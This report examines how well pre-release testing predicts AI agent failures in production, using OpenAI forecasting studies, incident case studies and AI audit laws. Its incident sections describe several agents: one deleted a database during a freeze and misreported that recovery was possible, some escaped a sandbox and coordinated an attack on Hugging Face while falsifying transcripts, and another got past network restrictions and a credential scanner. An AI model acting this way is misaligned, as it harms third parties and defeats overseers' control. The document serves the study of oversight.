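This is a good result for the tool simulator, but it doesn't validate a forecast of how agents behave. A judge may fail to tell two records apart even though the agent misbehaves more often in one setting than the other. In a more relevant check, GPT-5.4 redid its own work and misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real records, but this tested the environment rather than a prediction about a new model.

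In the forecast reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 seemed slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, such as ignoring users' limits on what code it could change. Nearly all of this misaligned behaviour was minor. Behaviour at the second-highest severity level occurred at a rate of 0.01% for both models, and none reached the highest level. The card came out with the model, so it couldn't compare these forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour, and the research paper doesn't make that comparison either.

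Even if the forecast proves accurate, it concerns employees of an AI company who want code written. Some of the shop's customers will lie to the agent to get money out of it, which those employees don't do. OpenAI describes the results as an additional signal about the risks of its own internal use and says they don't directly measure safety for outside customers.

The same card reports a test of the software that looked for misbehaviour. On 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour, the software rated the problem as serious 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the software's instructions, to imitate a type of failure nobody had thought of. Without it, the software rated fewer than half of the cases as serious, though 95% received the next rating down or higher. Human reviewers mostly read only the cases rated serious, so they would probably have missed many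 new types of failure.

### What the forecasts leave out

In their main study, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all traffic through OpenAI's API. A company's refund agent would normally use the API, and its customers would attach photographs of receipts, so the published accuracy figures don't cover this kind of agent.

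The simulation also generates only one new reply per conversation and takes the earlier replies from the old model, so it can't show what happens when a customer reacts to an odd remark the new model made early on. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may be true of chat, but an agent's early mistakes can change which records it later looks up and what payments it makes.

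The researchers used the same grader for the forecast and the live rate. This is the right way to test the simulation, but it doesn't detect the grader's own mistakes. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it will miss about half in both the simulation and production, and the forecast will still look accurate. For many dishonest behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's chain of thought to identify the model's intent, and future models may reason less openly.

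OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, which would be once a day at a shop that handles 200,000 messages a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Developers could deliberately replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this, but Williams and colleagues leave that to future work.

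A similar limit applies to detecting new types of failure. The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found none, as predicted. The researchers assumed that the audit would catch any new type of misalignment that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 samples, which let them rule out new types more common than 2.86 in 100,000. A new type just below that rate could go undetected and still occur at the shop five or six times a day.

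The final step, checking the forecast, can also fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company had changed its simulation too much to fairly check the harmful-content forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. OpenAI promises to prioritise such checks in future. Improving the simulation is sensible, but a developer who wants credit for a forecast should keep the old version running until the forecast has been checked.

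The card reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its live rates to within a median factor of 1.2, which suggests that the environment has improved. But this figure measures only environment error, and a reader could easily mistake it for the accuracy of the GPT-5.6 forecast.

No independent replication seems to have appeared. Another AI developer could attempt one with its own traffic, but outsiders would need access to private conversations.

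### A public version for outside auditors

An outside auditor can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, only a little better than guessing.

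Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could have been due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. If an auditor forecast 20 failures a day this way, the true number could plausibly be from 2 to 220. Such a forecast could help the auditor tell a common problem from a rare one, but not check whether an agent meets a limit on its failure rate.

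The forecasts were worst for the behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error they report for all misaligned behaviours, a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, because most of those behaviours are also classed as agent-related. The direction of the finding is more believable than its size. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so the data offer little evidence about an agent that spends an hour working with tools.

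Public conversations may work better for comparing models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two methods ranked the models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.973). This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios about high-stakes misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may partly measure a model's general quality, in which case a good ranking on either would be weaker evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour than it appears.

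### Extrapolating to rare failures

To account for failures too rare to appear in any test of practical size, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test was to fail, even if it passed. Suppose a fraudulent request fools the refund agent once in 1,000 attempts. A single trial will almost certainly pass, but the request is more dangerous than one that works once in a million attempts. The paper calls a request's chance of causing a failure its elicitation probability.

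They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of requests increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that one request in $n$ reaches, they find that it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

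Suppose the shop's testers write 1,000 fraudulent requests and measure each one's elicitation probability. One in 100 reaches at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 reaches 0.1%. The value of $-\ln Q$ has then fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If it keeps falling by that factor with every tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the most dangerous request, roughly |
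|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% |

Among 100,000 fraudulent requests, the testers would expect to find one that succeeds about once every 49 times it is sent, although no request in the test succeeded nearly that often. Someone who found that request could keep sending it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using software to write 100,000 requests for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the most dangerous of up to 90,000 requests was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000.

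Some of the other forecasts must have been very far off, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, and overestimates are the safer error. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the elicitation probabilities instead of just the highest, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which the researchers could calculate without generating any replies, although the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they generated 100 or more replies to each request and checked for a key word. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most dangerous request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. This version is closer to what a buyer could do, but it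 needs far more replies than an ordinary test.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to multiple-choice questions that tested, for example, whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down. They varied the model's standing instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the misaligned answer, with an average error of five percentage points. They acknowledge that a model may act differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

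The method accounts for the larger number of requests in production, but not for a change in the mix of requests. The researchers drew the test requests and the "production" requests from the same source, and extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. At that limit, the shop's 3,000 tests would support a forecast for 3 million requests, about 15 days of traffic, if live requests resembled the tests. The simulated attackers also didn't adapt, so real attackers could find the dangerous requests much sooner than the curve predicts.

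Jones and colleagues also have to name a behaviour before they can forecast it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) expects some failures to emerge only across the full range of real use, and proposes looking for them in users' responses. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misalignment whenever outside customers' agents use tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

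## Incidents that earlier tests did not predict

Some failures emerge only in real use, as Sheahan expects, and for a few of them we know something about the earlier tests. For each incident, we can ask what the developer had tested, what happened, how people discovered it, and why the tests did not predict it. The test suite may have left out the setting, tested cases in the wrong proportions, or had no check for that type of failure. Often the developer has never published its earlier tests, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

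### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. The failure was in what the model wrote rather than in actions it took through tools, but OpenAI described its earlier tests in unusual detail.

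Before launching the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users. It then gave the update to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off after they had spent time talking to it. OpenAI weighed this warning against the good results and decided to launch.

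OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but no test in its release process measured it.

A larger trial with real users might not have helped. OpenAI judged the update in the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update was also the first in which OpenAI trained the model on those ratings, so the model was tested partly on the same kind of rating it had been trained to earn. OpenAI thinks this change weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A refund agent trained and tested on customer satisfaction would have the same problem, because customers are happiest when they get a refund.

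OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI probably found the problem quickly largely because the failure was common and visible in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to its expert testers, and has promised to block releases based on judgements like theirs even when the numbers look good. That seems sensible, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so this one case can't show how much weight to give such unease.

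### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was about a week into building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. This was false, according to Lemkin's posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described the feature that restored the data.

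Replit's earlier tests are undocumented. Rabanser and colleagues write that internal assessments had rated the agent as capable, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone had declared a freeze and checked that the agent obeyed it. Replit may have tested freezes on short tasks but not on projects that had gone on for days. It may also never have tested them, in which case its suite lacked a check for a predictable failure.

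Most of the evidence comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion "unacceptable". The agent said it had panicked on seeing empty results, but this is much weaker evidence, because the agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

Lemkin, the customer, found the failure himself, and it doesn't seem to have been isolated. Two days after reporting the deletion, he wrote that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds, and that Replit gave him no way to enforce one. A freeze that exists only as an instruction to the model depends on the model following it. Replit's main fix was to separate development and production databases automatically, which works much like the cap in the shop's payment software.

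### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack software. Agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and took full control of at least one server. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but no OpenAI customer data was affected.

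OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and considered it sound, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. ExploitGym measured whether a model could hack a given target but did not check whether the model attacked anything else.

Cheating on tests was already a well-known failure, but the usual tests did not include a setting in which many agents could cooperate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others.

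This undermines the arithmetic of testing agents one at a time, which assumes that one agent's failure has no effect on the next. Suppose an agent on its own has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to reach other agents. A tester who runs a single agent will almost always see nothing wrong. If a company runs 10,000 such agents at once, the chance that at least one finds the way is

$$1 - (1-0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

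The other 9,999 then only have to find what it left for them. This also matters to the refund agent's owner if she runs many copies that can all write to the same order notes.

The agents' tasks were also a major factor in the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR says that some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed from the test's public description that the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

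A test suite for the refund agent would probably contain few impossible tasks, because testers usually write tasks that have a correct answer. But a customer may spend an hour insisting on a refund for an order that doesn't exist.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An agent left its first message for other agents on 12 May, and by late May an internal team had noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff made repairs and then allowed the tests to resume, but the managers in charge didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and a day later it connected its agents to the attack.

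OpenAI believes the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had such monitors at the time but wasn't running them on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tuned its monitoring after studying the incident, so it may do worse on incidents unlike this one.

METR's count of 700 comes from the best outside evidence available, which still has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to read much of them. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a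 small scale. A grader that reads only transcripts would have the same difficulty, which is another reason to check what happened in the environment.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent was being tested internally and had been given the task of finding information on public spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in November 2026 to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found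 no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The Medicare agent had only a research question to answer, whereas OpenAI had told the agents in the Hugging Face attack to hack something, which is a reason to discount that attack somewhat. Published accounts don't cover whether OpenAI had ever tested what the Medicare agent would do when a website refused to give it data, so we can't tell whether the earlier tests left out such refusals or included them without checking how the agent responded.

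This breach took much longer to discover than the others. OpenAI found it in a later review of what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agrees that the breach might never have been discovered without the email.

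### Failures in tests and failures in production

| Incident | Where it happened | Earlier tests | Why they gave no warning | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Production | Good results | No check for sycophancy | OpenAI, within days |
| Replit database | Production | Not published | Unknown | The customer |
| Hugging Face | Internal test with real effects outside it | OpenAI had tested the environment | Unknown flaws, and agents that cooperated | OpenAI, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers |
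| Medicare portal | Internal test with real effects outside it | Not published | Unknown | OpenAI, within eight weeks |

The agents in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents were being tested, but they broke into computers that belonged to other people. The incidents were therefore unlike a normal test failure, which harms nobody and lets the developer repair the agent before customers depend on it.

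The Hugging Face agents are also poor evidence about the products that OpenAI sells. They ran without the safeguards that customers get, on extremely hard tasks and with an unusually large amount of reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This suggests that a buyer shouldn't treat the 700 attacking agents as a forecast. But a 100-fold reduction can still leave many failures. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.05%, and the same rate somehow applied to the shop's requests, there would still be 100 failures a day.

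These two incidents show that a test can be as dangerous as production. If the refund agent can reach the internet from its test environment, the testers need the same limits and monitoring that they would want after launch, even though no money moves in the test.

### Trouble that tests did find

Tests have also caught serious misbehaviour. In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, all of them in 10 of the runs. The share of runs affected, about 8%, is more useful than the number of actions, because several actions in one run are hardly independent. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 4% to 15%. But even 40 runs would be enough to detect a failure this common, since at an 8% rate they would have about a 97% chance of including at least one.

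AISI's later hacking exercises with GPT-6 Astra were even more useful because they pointed to a partial remedy. Astra almost stopped attacking simulated outside targets when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, and developers could start writing clearer instructions immediately.

Tests can also stop a release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, the tests served their purpose. But nobody will find out how often the model would have misbehaved with customers, so the decision can't be checked the way Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts.

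After testing a model, a developer can let a few people use it under close watch before releasing it fully. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes doing this with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI's staff used the model, several types of failure appeared that the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network, then followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's. Earlier models had given up at the same point, so their clean record in that environment was due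 more to a lack of persistence than to respect for the restriction, and it did not show how a more persistent model would behave. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but six later record-setting entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and got a credential past a scanner meant to block it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a grader that judges actions one at a time can approve all of them.

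OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows an entire task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It also says that models that improved on the new tests then behaved better in real use. It gives no figures for these results, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The claim about the tests is still reasonable, because a test built from a real failure at least covers behaviour that occurs in practice.

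OpenAI also wrote in the post that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The post appeared on 20 July, the day the company's investigators connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The statement was about one model in monitored use, and the attack came from tests without that kind of monitoring, so the two are consistent. But a reader could easily have taken the statement to cover OpenAI's agents in general.

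### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

These cases are all incidents that people already knew about and that looked important enough to investigate. When a test stops a bad release, or correctly predicts that an agent will behave well, there is usually no incident to report, so these cases don't show that tests usually fail.

Incident reports also rarely include the number of runs that went well, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge about their registry. We know that Replit's agent deleted one database, but not whether it had worked on 10,000 projects by then or 10 million, and those totals would suggest very different failure rates.

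The number of reported incidents depends on how hard a company looks and how much it discloses. Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year. One searches all its records and publishes the 30 it finds, while the other searches a few, finds three and publishes one. A public database would make the first developer look 30 times worse. OpenAI, by its own account, is now spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour, and has notified over 100 organisations. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases like OpenAI's involving Australian government websites. That may reflect better-behaved models or a less thorough search, and we can't determine which from the number of known cases. If regulators compare developers by their incident counts, they will give developers a reason to search less, which is one argument for making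 disclosure a legal duty.

Recent periods look safer than they were because incidents take time to discover. A count of known June 2026 incidents made at the end of August would not have included the Medicare breach.

Large and strange incidents get most of the attention. Newspapers would never report a refund agent that quietly pays the wrong person twice a week, but over a year it would probably cost the shop more than most of the incidents they do report.

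### Attempts to calculate a rate

Monitoring data avoid some of these problems, because the developer knows how many runs it has watched. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes a system that OpenAI used for five months to monitor tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. About 1,000 conversations triggered an alert of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered one of the highest severity. That is between one alert in 10,000 runs and one in 90,000, depending on what "tens of millions" means. At the shop's volume, that rate would produce roughly 2 to 20 alerts a day.

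The true rate of misbehaviour could be lower than this, because many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately trying to provoke the agents, or higher, because the monitor may have missed some failures. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which suggests that it catches the failures people notice. However, employees and the monitor could both miss a failure that looks like good work.

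If we accept the monitor's verdicts, the rule of three puts the rate of the most severe misbehaviour below about one in 3 million runs, even if there were only 10 million runs. That limit applies only to the runs the monitor covered. OpenAI says that before the Hugging Face incident it monitored most of its internal coding agents' work, but it did not monitor the ExploitGym runs at all. The very low rate in the monitored work therefore did not rule out a major incident elsewhere in the company's work.

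OpenAI's search of its old records allows an even cruder calculation. If "billions" of runs means 2 billion, and each of 100 notified organisations represents one bad run, the failure rate would be one in 20 million. A developer would need about 60 million random tests without a failure to show that an agent's failure rate is no higher than that. At that rate, the shop, with 73 million requests a year, would still have three or four such failures annually.

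Neither assumption is safe. Hundreds of agents attacked a single organisation, Hugging Face, and many of the 2 billion runs may have had no internet access. The search also isn't finished. The figure could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, and it is useful mainly for comparison with the rate inside ExploitGym. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents there and that about 700 of them, between 0.7% and 7%, joined the attack. That rate is at least 100,000 times the crude average for all runs. A buyer may therefore learn almost nothing from an accurate published average about the few situations in which an agent is most likely to do damage.

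Better estimates of incident rates would require more access than outsiders now have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search a developer's training data automatically, count how often similar incidents occurred, and remove parts of the data to see whether the misbehaviour changes. The count would supply the missing denominator for training. The denominator for customers' use of the finished product would have to come from customers' own records, which a business may be reluctant to share if its agent has been paying the wrong people.

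## What laws and certification schemes accept as evidence

Regulators who can't see how often an agent fails in production have to rely on evidence such as test reports, audits or certificates. The EU's AI Act and recent laws in California and Illinois all either call for tests or regulate audits. None of these laws accepts a passed test as proof that an agent is safe, so the owner of the refund agent can't settle a dispute by producing her 3,000 clean results and score of 97.

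### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest testing duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 9 requires the provider (usually the developer) to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act sets no maximum failure rate. It requires only that the thresholds suit the system's purpose, so the provider chooses them.

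Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes protection against inputs designed to make the model err. The provider must give accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the Article doesn't require a confidence interval.

For most high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly deal with some biometric systems and with products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. A provider whose system passes can sell it throughout the EU. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years, or five for AI in regulated products, and the body can withdraw it earlier if the system stops meeting the requirements.

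A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider can therefore avoid some new assessments by describing future changes in advance. This is reasonable for minor updates, but replacing an agent's underlying model can change its behaviour in ways nobody could have described.

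If a system meets an official European standard, authorities presume that it complies with whichever of the Act's requirements the standard covers. Under Article 82, they can still demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but presents a risk.

The EU AI Act gives more weight to data from live use than the American laws do. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner for a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

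Companies don't have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent even then, because paying refunds is not on the list.

The provider of the underlying model may also have duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must evaluate these models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and report serious incidents. These duties already apply, and the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the tests cover the model, so the shop can't assume the results apply to its own payment tool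 or order notes.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European standard exists, although only the standard would bring a legal presumption of compliance. The code asks for rigorous evaluations, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluators. A provider can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if the provider searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception may matter for some time, since few people have the necessary skills.

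### American standards for agents

The United States has no equivalent federal law. CAISI has begun an initiative to encourage industry standards for agents. NIST's guidance on testing is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify agents, so following the guidance gives a company no legal protection by itself.

The guidance could still gain legal weight through the states. California's new rules require auditors to list the standards they apply, and give NIST's as an example. If an agent standard specified a fixed attack suite, auditors would probably run only that suite. In CAISI's own hijacking tests, new attacks did far better than existing ones, which is a good argument against specifying a fixed suite.

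### California's two audit laws

In September 2026, California enacted one law that recognises expert auditors and another that registers auditors generally. Neither law requires companies to be audited.

The first law, SB 813, calls the expert auditors independent verification organisations. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. For the refund agent, an auditor might check how the shop protects customers' addresses, because California requires businesses to protect personal data. The auditor wouldn't have to measure how often the agent pays the wrong person.

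An earlier version of the bill would have come closer to that. It defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. A California State Assembly analysis describes a draft in which a state commission would also have set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", using criteria that included robustness in operation. The final law drops both standards. This is a loss for buyers, but a sensible minimum would have been hard to set because nobody knows how test scores relate to failures in production.

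The legal effect of an audit changed even more. Suppose an AI system damages a customer's property and she sues its developer. These are the three rules that legislators considered:

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit |
|---|---|
| Early draft | An affirmative defence to liability if the system was certified at the time |
| Later draft | The court presumes the developer took reasonable care, unless the customer proves otherwise |
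| Enacted law | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Under the early draft, a certificate would have come close to guaranteeing the developer protection from liability, but it would not have guaranteed that customers were safe. A system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 might deserve its certificate and still harm somebody every day, and the developer could have used the same defence against each victim. Under the enacted law, the court can consider the audit alongside anything else known about the system, including its record in production.

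A law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026) calls the meaning of the enacted phrase unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. It advises companies to decide deliberately whether to have one and to document the decision. However, the clause refers to an audit that "has been performed" and doesn't mention passing, so an audit that found serious problems would be relevant too. The customer could use it to argue that the company had known about them. For that reason, some companies will fix what the auditor finds, while others may decide not to have an audit.

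SB 813 also requires the state agency in charge to let companies reuse earlier audits where practicable. Mondaq's examples include ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and SOC 2, a type of report on a service company's controls. Reuse requires an analysis of any gaps, according to Mondaq. It will save money, but an audit done for another purpose may also describe an older version of the agent.

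The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts covered audits to register from January 2029. Under the enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit report must include the scope, the results with supporting documents, and the audit's limitations. The auditor must disclose anything within the scope that they did not assess and any material gaps in access to information or systems.

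Such a report would answer many of the questions a buyer should ask about the refund agent. But the auditor gives it to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The owner could put "independently audited" on her website without publishing the page of limitations.

The state may soon ask for more evidence. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order that brought the registry forward to 2027. Mondaq reports that he also asked for recommendations, by 16 November 2026, on placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies to check the companies' risk assessments. An on-site auditor could see how a developer handles a bad result, which a finished test report may not show.

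### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 and made audits compulsory for the largest developers. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay an independent third party to audit its compliance every year.

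The framework describes the thresholds the developer has set for considering a model dangerous, the measures it takes in response, and its use of outside evaluators. Suppose one company promises to stop a release if a model completes any of ten dangerous tasks, and another promises to stop only if it completes all ten. Both can get a clean audit by keeping their promises, even if the second company releases a much more dangerous model. Readers therefore have to compare the frameworks to interpret the audits.

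SB 315 is also about catastrophic risk, which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even if the refund agent wrongly paid $100 on every one of its 200,000 daily requests, it would take 50 days to lose $1 billion. The shop isn't a frontier developer in any case, so the most it gets from the law is some information about the company that made its model.

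Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that developers must publish a redacted summary of each audit and share it with the state's emergency agency and attorney general. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls "outside a controlled test" in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm.

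Lawyers could dispute where a controlled test ends. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began in a test and ended up on another company's servers. If a developer can describe such a run as a controlled test, the state may not learn of some of the behaviour it most needs to know about. The exception still makes sense for ordinary red teaming, because without it a developer that tested its models thoroughly would have to report every alarming result.

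A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so a large developer may worry more about publicity than the fine. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. People harmed by a model can't sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

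### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page accord on frontier models. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
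2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

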